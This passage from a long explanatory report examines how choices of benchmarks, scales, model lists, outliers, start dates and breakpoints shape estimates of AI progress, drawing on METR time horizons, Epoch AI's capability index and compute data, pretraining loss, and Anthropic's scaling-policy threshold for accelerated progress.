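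Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and reasoning. Lewis found that their slopes (the α in the ECI formula, which sets how sharply a benchmark separates models) averaged about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, or about 2 times without regularisation. If the charts share this flaw, their agreement about 2024 is weak evidence that AI progress sped up.

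He rightly calls this case far from conclusive. Sharper benchmarks don't distort the ECI if the fitted slopes account for them properly, and the data are also consistent with that explanation. The S-curve alone also can't bend the ECI very far. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the usual S-curve.

#### Replies to Lewis

One commenter objected that steady gains in the ECI are exponential improvement, which is correct on the odds scale. The ECI formula makes a model's odds of success on a benchmark equal to e^(α(C − D)), so if capability C rises by 0.55 a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found, the odds on a benchmark with a slope α of 1 grow about 1.7-fold each year. This is close to Lewis's own view that the two charts show the same thing, but he still objects that the odds of answering a benchmark question are a poor unit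 for general ability, just as a student with twice the odds of passing a maths exam is not twice as good at maths.

Another commenter responded to his suggestion that economic measures are the least bad alternative. The commenter agreed that revenue is a good number, but noted that its trend implies Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Money has clear units, but extrapolating a trend in it can be as unreliable as extrapolating any other trend.

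A third commenter asked how to test whether Lewis was right, and suggested refitting the ECI with different curves or scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis guessed that the 2024 speed-up would survive a change of curve and shrink only mildly with older benchmarks. He would not take that as proof that the speed-up was real, but thought its disappearance would be strong evidence against it. These tests would be worth running because they bear directly on the shared flaw he suspects.

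Lewis's argument undermines the step from "horizons are growing exponentially" to "AI is getting exponentially more capable". It doesn't affect forecasts of when a fitted line will reach a one-month horizon, because that date is the same whether the axis shows hours, doublings or ECI points, provided the analyst redraws the axis without refitting the line.

### Whether ten times longer is always the same step

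METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, which fall into 79 families of similar tasks.

Their starting point was METR's S-curve with the same steepness for every AI, which predicted results better than METR's original version on nearly every test they used. They then replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, a spline made of smoothly joined pieces:

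log-odds of success = a − β × f(log₂ t).

Here, a is the AI's ability, t is the time the task takes people, and β is the steepness, shared by all the AIs. The only restriction on f is that longer tasks can't be easier. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

Their other model uses item-response theory, the statistics behind the ECI and many school tests. Each task gets its own difficulty, which can be above or below what its length suggests, and tasks in the same family tend to deviate in the same direction. The model also accounts for the strong similarity between an AI's repeated attempts at the same task. An AI succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of tasks, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

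Nguyen and Fithian fitted each model on four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until every family had been held out. Both models predicted more accurately than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's published confidence intervals. The three models gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs, so the reanalysis barely affects the recent end of METR's chart.

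The fitted curve f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. An AI therefore needs much less extra ability to extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and so take up the same height on a logarithmic chart.

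Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each AI's ability, suitably rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch and produced a good chart of ability, but one whose labels in minutes are misleading for GPT-4-era models.

Nguyen and Fithian state that they do not challenge the exponential growth, and METR's line still rises steadily in their reanalysis. They are more concerned about what happens when evaluators add longer tasks. Beyond 30 hours, the conversion from human time to difficulty could turn flat again, and small gains in ability would then produce large jumps in horizons. It could also turn steep, and horizons would then seem to stall. An analyst who assumes the conversion is a straight line would miss either change.

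### Which success rate to demand

Nobody would hire an assistant who succeeds only half the time, and METR also publishes an 80% horizon beside its headline 50% one. With logarithms to base 2, METR's formula gives

50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon = 2^(ln 4 / β).

At METR's average steepness of β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. That gap is 2.3 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon.

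If every model has the same β, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is constant, so both have the same doubling time. With a separate β for each model, they can grow at different rates. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 2.5-fold, or 1.3 doublings, while Lewis calculates that the 80% horizon grew by only 40%, or half a doubling.

Lewis describes an oddity that explains part of this. Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks, and editing the data so that it passes all of them lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The fitted S-curve is symmetric, so extra successes on short tasks make it steeper, and the steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter length. The same edit raises the 80% horizon, as better performance should. In this respect the 80% horizon is the more sensible measure, but it still depends on the fitted curve, and Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results better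 than the simpler curve at both success rates.

### Perfect scores in the ECI

The ECI has a different problem at the top of the scale. Its S-curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a score of exactly 100% implies that a model's capability is infinitely far above the benchmark's difficulty. An analyst has to clip such scores, replacing them with a slightly lower value such as 99% or 99.9%.

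The two values look almost identical, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the difference is 2.3 units of capability, or about four years of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured. The effect is smaller when the capability estimate also uses other benchmarks. The difference hardly changes a fit that measures errors in percentage points, but it counts in full when the errors are measured in log-odds.

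Epoch AI has since moved the ECI to a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior assumptions and produces a range of plausible values for each model. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of clipping value affects the new version. The best models are the most likely to score 100%, so this choice would have the most influence at the end of the trend line, where readers look for signs of a speed-up.

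### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Some researchers would rather avoid benchmarks altogether. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Pachocki published the perplexities of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5.

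Loss needs no human timings, has no 100% ceiling and doesn't require new tests every year. It also tracks benchmark results fairly well over a limited range. Researchers compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks and found that average scores rose almost linearly with how well a model compresses text, which is the same skill as predicting it.

Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The choice of vertical axis would then help determine which models a company could build.

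Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on December 4 with the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. The most important is that companies measure it after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, so it misses the gains from that stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

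| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, and neither of these two is a reasoning model, so loss ranks models sensibly when they have had similar post-training.

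According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI. The two indexes agree closely on o1, which scores 142.7 on the public ECI, and fairly closely on o3, which scores 147.1.

The measures also give different dates for when progress sped up. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, when loss was falling slowly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models and finds that the logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed the rise of reasoning models and then seen a speed-up two years after the ECI's. The two charts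 are consistent if companies first got most of their gains from reinforcement learning and improved pretraining later.

The blogger gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI's kink has an ordinary explanation. In this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. gw considers this the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If gw is right, the steep part of the line is partly catching up, and extending it would overstate the pace of future progress.

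机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, describes a case in which loss and the capability index agree. An unreleased Anthropic model from November had much lower loss than earlier models and scored far above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on the index.

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, a drop of 3%. How large an improvement that is depends on the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, which nobody knows exactly. If the floor were 0.8, GPT-4.5 would have removed about 27% of the removable loss remaining after GPT-4o. If it were 0.5, the share would be 7%.

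The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training, so a company that trained on more code could lower its loss without improving much else. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data differed, they judged that loss on a fixed dataset could not compare the models fairly, so they used ten easy benchmarks instead and accepted noisier results. They found that better data had cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs 3.7-fold. If most pretraining progress comes from data, the difficulty of comparing loss across training datasets affects the main changes that a loss chart should capture.

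oaoage reports that companies test on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two loss curves but not their levels. Even the slopes are comparable only if the two codebases differ in difficulty by a constant amount. Code that is easier to predict leaves less loss to remove, and the same improvement in a model would then produce a flatter line. Kaplan also warns that a company could shift its figures by changing how it organises training or formats the test, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic instead proposes to track several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

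## Choosing which models count and which are outliers

Analysts have published growth rates for training compute ranging from about twofold to elevenfold a year. Their lists of models overlap but are not identical, and they cover different periods. The rates vary this much even though compute seems easier to chart than ability, because an arithmetic operation is the same unit in 2012 as in 2026 and nobody has to pick tasks.

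### Three estimates of the same growth

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. A two-year doubling time, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold rise. The main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers 15 results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. OpenAI aimed for each estimate to be accurate to within a factor of two or three.

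OpenAI removed no outliers, but it counted only results that used a lot of compute, which had much the same effect. An appendix lists six important results that used little compute and were left out of the trend. One is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second). AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network at the start of the chart, took about 0.0055. On a line from AlexNet to the Transformer, compute doubles every 14 months. OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the Transformer, since it wanted to know how much compute the most demanding projects used, but its 3.4-month doubling time doesn't describe AI research in general.

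Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each had to advance the state of the art and meet a test of importance, such as 1,000 citations. New papers haven't had time to collect citations, so from 2020 onwards the researchers relied on their own judgement. They removed five models that used unusually little compute for their date, often from new areas such as poker, and kept those that used an unusually large amount. They found that compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022.

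Sevilla and colleagues also thought that the field had split in two. Starting with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as everyone else. Training compute for these 16 large-scale models doubled every 9.9 months (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 17.1), while compute for the rest continued to double every 5.7 months. The team disclosed that they had picked the large-scale models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold to match. They also tried two looser thresholds, which raised the number of large-scale models in that comparison from 20 to 26 and then 32, and the doubling time from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6. The exact threshold therefore made little difference. Splitting the models matters much more, because compute for the large-scale models then grows at about half the pace of the rest.

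Sevilla and colleagues also checked OpenAI's result. Their longer list of models gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for September 2012 to December 2017, so OpenAI's estimate was about right for that period. They also describe a 2021 analysis in which Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list and concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 in 2020 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

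Epoch AI maintains the database that grew out of the 2022 paper. In 2024 it replaced the statistical threshold with a simpler rule that counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Under this rule, frontier compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, while the old threshold gives 3.7-fold on the same data. The latest estimate, in its *Trends in AI* (2026), covers only language models and counts the top five.

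| Analysis | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known results with high compute | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models except low outliers | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Top ten at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
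| Epoch AI | Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

### The rate in 2025 and 2026

According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the 90% confidence interval for the latest estimate of growth in training compute is 4- to 6-fold a year. Growth between the largest known training runs is within that range or just below it. In Epoch AI's list of models, GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 operations in May 2020, GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10^26 in July 2025. Compute therefore grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

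The data for 2026 are much sparser. In July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest known run, a year after its release. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they stopped doing larger runs or didn't disclose them.

Spending gives indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Each dollar also buys about 49% more chip performance every year. If both companies get the average price, their computing power is growing about 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year, respectively. But these totals include experiments and serving customers, and Epoch AI has warned that there is too little evidence to draw stable trend lines through such figures.

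A rate of 4- to 5-fold a year therefore has good support up to mid-2025. Extending it through 2026 is reasonable, but it is a forecast. The rate also can't hold forever, because the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

### How far one model can move a line

Least squares, the usual way to fit a straight line, gives

slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

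Here xᵢ is a model's release date, x̄ is the average date and yᵢ is the logarithm of the model's compute. The further a model's date is from the average, the more its compute affects the slope. A model released exactly on the average date has no effect on the slope.

Suppose five models come out a year apart and use 1, 4, 16, 64 and 4,096 units of compute. The first four quadruple every year, and the last uses 16 times as much as that pattern predicts. Counted in doublings, the values are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 12, so the slope is

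(−2×0 − 1×2 + 0×4 + 1×6 + 2×12) / 10 = 2.8 doublings a year.

Without the last model, the slope is 2, or 4-fold growth a year. Including it raises the growth rate to 7-fold a year. The table shows how the result changes if a different model is 16 times too large instead.

| Model that is 16 times too large | Growth per year | Doubling time | Distance above the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 6.0 months | – |
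| First | 2.3× | 10 months | 3× |
| Middle | 4.0× | 6.0 months | 9× |
| Last | 7.0× | 4.3 months | 3× |

An analyst who removes the point furthest from the line would drop the middle model, which does not distort the slope. The last model seems to fit fairly well because it has pulled the line towards itself. An analyst should therefore judge a suspicious point by fitting the line without it and measuring how far the point lies from that line.

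Each model has more influence on the fitted slope when the trend includes fewer models or covers a shorter period. If the 12 models in Kwa and colleagues' time-horizon trend were evenly spaced over six years, halving the newest model's horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 207 days to about 216. With seven models evenly spaced over 15 months, halving the newest model's horizon would change the slope about seven times as much.

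Epoch AI's 2024 analysis left out two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, that had used far more compute than anything else in 2017. Including them leaves the estimated growth rate for 2010 to 2024 at 5.3-fold a year, because late 2017 is near the middle of that period. But Epoch AI also found that growth slowed around 2018, and the two systems come at the start of the slower period. Including them lowers the estimated growth rate for that period from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

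### The outliers that shrank

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) put both AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 operations, more than ten times any earlier model. Epoch AI's current list puts AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20, both at least 150 times lower than before. AlphaGo Zero is now only the fifth-largest model by compute at its release, and a Google translation system from the previous year used ten times as much.

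Epoch AI's *Changelog* contains no explanation. Most of the original compute went to simulated games that the systems played to generate training data, so Epoch AI may no longer count those games.

The revision also removes the best evidence for the stall Lyzhov reported. If GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the line between them gives a doubling time of four and a half years. On the current figures, GPT-3 used nearly 480 times as much, and the doubling time is 3.5 months, almost exactly what OpenAI found in 2018. Analysts had debated for years whether to include two points whose values were uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

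### Frontier rules and their side effects

Some analysts count every notable release, others only models that set a record, and others the top few at each date. Epoch AI tested every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty and got growth rates between 5.15- and 5.44-fold a year. In a separate analysis, it found similar slopes for the top five, ten and fifteen, and for start years from 2017 to 2019. These results are reassuring because Epoch AI's database defined frontier models as the top five in January 2025 and now uses the top ten.

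The choice between frontier models and all notable models matters much more. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extending those rates from GPT-3 to July 2025 gives a largest training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations at the slower rate and 6 × 10^27 at the faster one, a fiftyfold difference. Grok 4's training compute fell between the two, closer to the lower figure.

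Narrowing the list to one kind of model can make growth look faster. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, largely because they started small and caught up with the rest of AI. After mid-2020, compute for the ten largest grew about 5-fold a year. For OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, the rate is 10.9-fold, but that estimate uses five models and has a confidence interval from 4.0 to 62.6. Epoch AI rightly prefers the larger sample.

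#### Records and measurement error

A model can set a record because it used a lot of compute or because somebody overestimated its compute, so estimates for record-setting models tend to be too high. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives three levels of confidence, with 90% intervals of 3-fold, 10-fold and 31-fold in either direction. GPT-4's estimate is in the least certain group. If ten models used the same compute and each estimate had a 10-fold interval, with errors that followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the highest estimate would typically be almost nine times too high. With 3-fold intervals, it would be almost three times too high.

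As with METR's horizons, a constant exaggeration would leave the slope unchanged. But if recent estimates are less certain than older ones, the exaggeration grows over time and makes the line too steep. There is some reason to worry about this, since Epoch AI had to infer the compute of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores.

Removing a record-setting model can also change which other models count as records. Sevilla and colleagues counted seven record-setting models from 2016 to 2022. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, they counted nine, because smaller models then qualified as records. In their table, the doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5, although their text gives the first figure as one year.

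#### Missing plateaus

A chart that plots only models that set a new record for training compute has no points for periods when no model set one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, because it was concentrating on training methods applied after pretraining. Such a chart therefore omits GPT-5 and shows a gap where compute went down.

Poleg's *Frontier training compute* instead uses Epoch AI's data to plot the highest value so far for every month, so months without a new record also count as evidence. The line from GPT-4 to Grok 4 rises 3.9-fold a year if it ends at Grok 4's release, but 2.6-fold if Grok 4's value is carried forward to July 2026. The lower figure is right if no company trained a larger model in the year after Grok 4's release, but misleading if one did without publishing the details.

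#### Frequent releases

Companies that release models more often can appear to progress faster. Suppose a company improves its best internal model 4-fold a year and releases it once a year. Its newest public model is then half a year old on average, and typically half as good as the internal one. If the company switches to monthly releases, the public model is typically only about 6% behind. Over a short period, that one-off gain looks like an acceleration, although the internal pace hasn't changed.

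Counting every release also inflates the sample when releases are frequent. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes three versions of NVIDIA's NVLM with the same release date and training compute. A regression treats them as three independent observations, so its confidence interval is too narrow.

### When it is reasonable to leave a model out

Epoch AI said it excluded the two AlphaGo systems because they played games and spent most of their compute on simulation, so they weren't typical of modern machine learning. This is a good kind of reason because it is about the systems themselves, and an analyst could have written it down before seeing any trend. But the 2019 systems AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also learned by playing simulated games, and Epoch AI named only the AlphaGo pair as exclusions. A rule about game-playing systems should cover all four. Epoch AI did publish the results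 with and without the AlphaGo pair, so readers can see how much the decision matters.

Sevilla and colleagues' choice of which models to count as large-scale in their 2022 paper is harder to defend, because they looked at the chart first and set the threshold to fit. This is the problem Gelman and Loken described, since with different data the researchers would probably have drawn the line elsewhere. Sevilla and colleagues also tried other thresholds, but that only tests where to draw the line, not whether there are two groups. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

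An analyst may also later find a good reason to exclude a model, such as an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100. But people may check only the points that look strange. If an analyst rechecks the estimate for one surprising model, the fair approach is to recheck the others of the same age and confidence level, because estimates that fall on the trend can be wrong too.

The Theil–Sen method sometimes makes removing outliers unnecessary. It calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median. In the example with the oversized last model, six of the ten pairs have a slope of 2 doublings a year and the other four have slopes from 3 to 6. The median is 2, the same slope as when the last model is left out.

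## Choosing the start date and the breakpoint

After choosing the tasks, scale and models, an analyst still has to decide when the trend line begins. METR fitted the results from version 1.1 of its task suite over two periods. Time horizons doubled every 196 days (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days (107 to 161) from 2023 onwards.

The two rates give 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth over one year, and about 640-fold and 16,000-fold growth over five. Each confidence interval is calculated for a fixed window, so it doesn't account for this difference. Over five years, the upper end of the long window's interval gives about 2,500-fold growth, slightly less than the lower end of the recent window's interval.

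Later start dates give even faster growth. The doubling time is about 110 days from 2024 onwards and about three months for 2025 alone.

### Arguments for the long and the recent window

The long window contains more models and covers more than one way of improving AI. Companies first scaled up pretraining, then learned to train models to follow instructions, then taught them to reason at length. A five-year forecast will probably span several such changes too, so the average rate of progress over the long window is a sensible guide.

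A long window also protects against mistaking a one-off gain for a new pace. Companies used little computing power for reinforcement learning at first, then increased it quickly until it began to rival pretraining, and they can't repeat that catch-up. Suppose horizons double every 131 days for two years and then go back to doubling every 196 days. The faster period adds almost two doublings, which brings every later milestone forward by about a year. A forecast that extended the 131-day trend for five years from the start would be about seven times too high.

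The recent window avoids the least reliable points. GPT-2's two-second horizon comes from very short tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, task length is a weak predictor of difficulty for AI. Those old models strongly influence the slope of a line that starts in 2019. Companies will also build their next few models with today's methods, not those of 2019.

New models haven't settled which trend is right. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the long trend implied a horizon of about 7 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, and the recent trend implied about 8. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was higher, at about 12 hours, but its very wide interval contains both values. Over such a short period, the two trends differ by much less than the error in a single measurement, and METR may have changed its tasks again by the time they have clearly separated.

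The choice of start date and breakpoint matters less for some conclusions than for others. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. He uses METR's horizons, with a doubling time of "four to seven months", to estimate a return to capability progress, which must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. His central estimate is 3.45. The return is proportional to the growth rate of horizons, so even if 3.45 assumed a four-month doubling time, a seven-month one would leave it near 2. His 95% interval, 0.60 to 8.22, is much wider than the range from 2 to 3.45, and he finds that progress in efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck than progress in capability.

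### Fitting a line that bends

Instead of discarding old data, an analyst can keep all of it and let the line change slope once:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T).

Here t is time and T is the breakpoint, the date at which the slope may change. Before T the line rises at rate b, and after T it rises at rate b + c. The slope ratio is

(b + c) / b = 1 + c/b.

A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. The two pieces of this formula meet at T. Some analysts fit two separate lines instead, which lets the trend jump at T as well as bend.

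*METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of a METR report, reports that Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 15 points a year until October 2025 and 29 points a year after that, a slope ratio of about 1.9.

The ratio is sensitive to the earlier slope because that slope is its denominator. The ratio would be 2.2 if the earlier slope were 13 points a year instead of 15, and 1.7 if it were 17. An analyst interested only in recent progress therefore still needs a good estimate of the earlier slope.

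### Testing for a break when nobody knows the date

Suppose progress is steady, but each score contains random error. Somewhere on the chart, a few scores that are too low by chance will be followed by a few that are too high, and a line that bends there will fit better than a straight one. An analyst who tries every date as the breakpoint and keeps the best fit will find that spot.

An ordinary significance test compares the change in slope with the changes that chance would produce at one date fixed in advance. If the date was found by searching, the change should be compared with the largest one that chance would produce at any of the dates searched. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. Trying ten break dates raises the false positive rate less than this, because neighbouring dates give similar results, but the increase is still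 serious. In the textbook case of a long series whose average may shift once, in the middle 70% of the data, an ordinary 5% test at the best-looking date gives a false positive about a third of the time. To be significant at the 5% level after the search, the shift has to be nearly three standard errors instead of two.

Analysts of AI progress have short series with a strong upward trend, so they can't simply look up this threshold. They can instead simulate steady trends, search each one for its best break, and see how often chance produces a break as large as the one in the real data. Choosing a date for an outside reason, such as the release of the first reasoning model, avoids searching for a break only if the analyst would have chosen the same date without seeing the chart.

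*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) accounts for the search. The benchmark measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight research tasks, with up to 40 hours on one AI chip per attempt, and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. A model's "compute multiplier" measures how much less chip time it needs than the best expert to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much time has a multiplier of 2.

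On a logarithmic scale, a single straight line explained 82% of the variation in frontier models' multipliers. The best-fitting break date was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and separate lines before and after it explained 96%. A test designed for an unknown break date gave p < 0.001. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it.

Jaffe and Sherburn computed confidence intervals from 1,000 random resamples of the tasks and runs, choosing the best break date again for each one. The interval for the recent doubling time, 1.7 to 5.0 months, therefore includes uncertainty about when the break happened. It doesn't overlap the earlier period's interval of 6.6 to 54 months. But every resample used the same models, so the intervals leave out how much the result depends on which models companies released.

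In the same runs, the break also depends on what the vertical axis measures. Jaffe and Sherburn computed a "performance multiplier", which compares the quality of the model's final result with the expert's and ignores how much chip time the model used. This measure had no significant break (p = 0.12) and fitted a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Models since December 2025 have therefore become much quicker at reaching an expert's score, while the quality of their final results has improved at about the old pace.

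This difference affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put a naive extrapolation of the compute multiplier's recent trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival date of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. A forecaster using the performance multiplier would have found no break in the trend to extrapolate.

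### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, meaning that the slope after that date was 1.9 times the slope before it. It publishes the scores, so anyone can try other dates. The table below uses only the models on its list up to December 2025 that set a record on release. It compares a straight line fitted to the models before the break with another fitted to the models after it.

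| First model on the chart | Slope ratio, break in April 2024 | Slope ratio, break in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's GLaM (December 2021) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13 | 4.3 |

The frontier sped up in every version, and the recent slope is always 14 or 15 points a year. The ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one varies because the line before the break is fitted to only three to eight models. Few models set records between GPT-4 and the spring of 2024, so a chart that starts with GPT-4 has an almost flat early line, and dividing by a slope near zero produces a very large ratio.

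The early scores are also uncertain. GPT-3.5 scores 119, with an interval of 104 to 122. If its true score were 109, the ratio in the second row for April 2024 would fall from 4.0 to 1.9, which is Epoch AI's own figure. The speed-up is therefore robust, but its size depends heavily on a few models from 2021 to 2023 tested on few benchmarks.

A trend can be split by model type instead of by date. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, and this split predicted new results better overall than the other curves Epoch AI tried. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after the break date, but it is not a reasoning model, and its score of 137 is below the 142 that o1 had reached two months earlier. A split by date puts GPT-4.5 in the fast period,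 while a split by type puts it in the slower group.

Splitting by type also gives the break a cause, though Epoch AI warns that this cause is imprecise. Within a few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, letting models produce long chains of reasoning, and spending more computing power on each answer, so no test on release dates can separate the effects of these changes.

Failing to find a break can also mislead. The WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so even a real change in slope would be hard to detect.

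### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic uses the slope ratio in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes which AI capabilities call for stronger precautions. One threshold in the policy is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version sets two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

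Applying the policy requires several of the choices described above: how long a fast spell must last to count as sustained, when AI began to contribute much, and when the new pace began.

#### How the ratio changed during 2026

Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, show how much the break date matters. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through eight of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a larger class, was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Mythos Preview came out before Opus 4.7 and scored higher, so Opus 4.7 set no record and Anthropic left it out of the slope-ratio calculation.

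The slope ratio implied by 5.8 extra points depends on when the bend began. If the line bends once and then passes through Mythos Preview's score, the ratio is 1.4 for a bend a year before that model, 1.9 for a bend six months before, and 3.6 for a bend two months before. The same score could therefore put the ratio well below the threshold or far above it.

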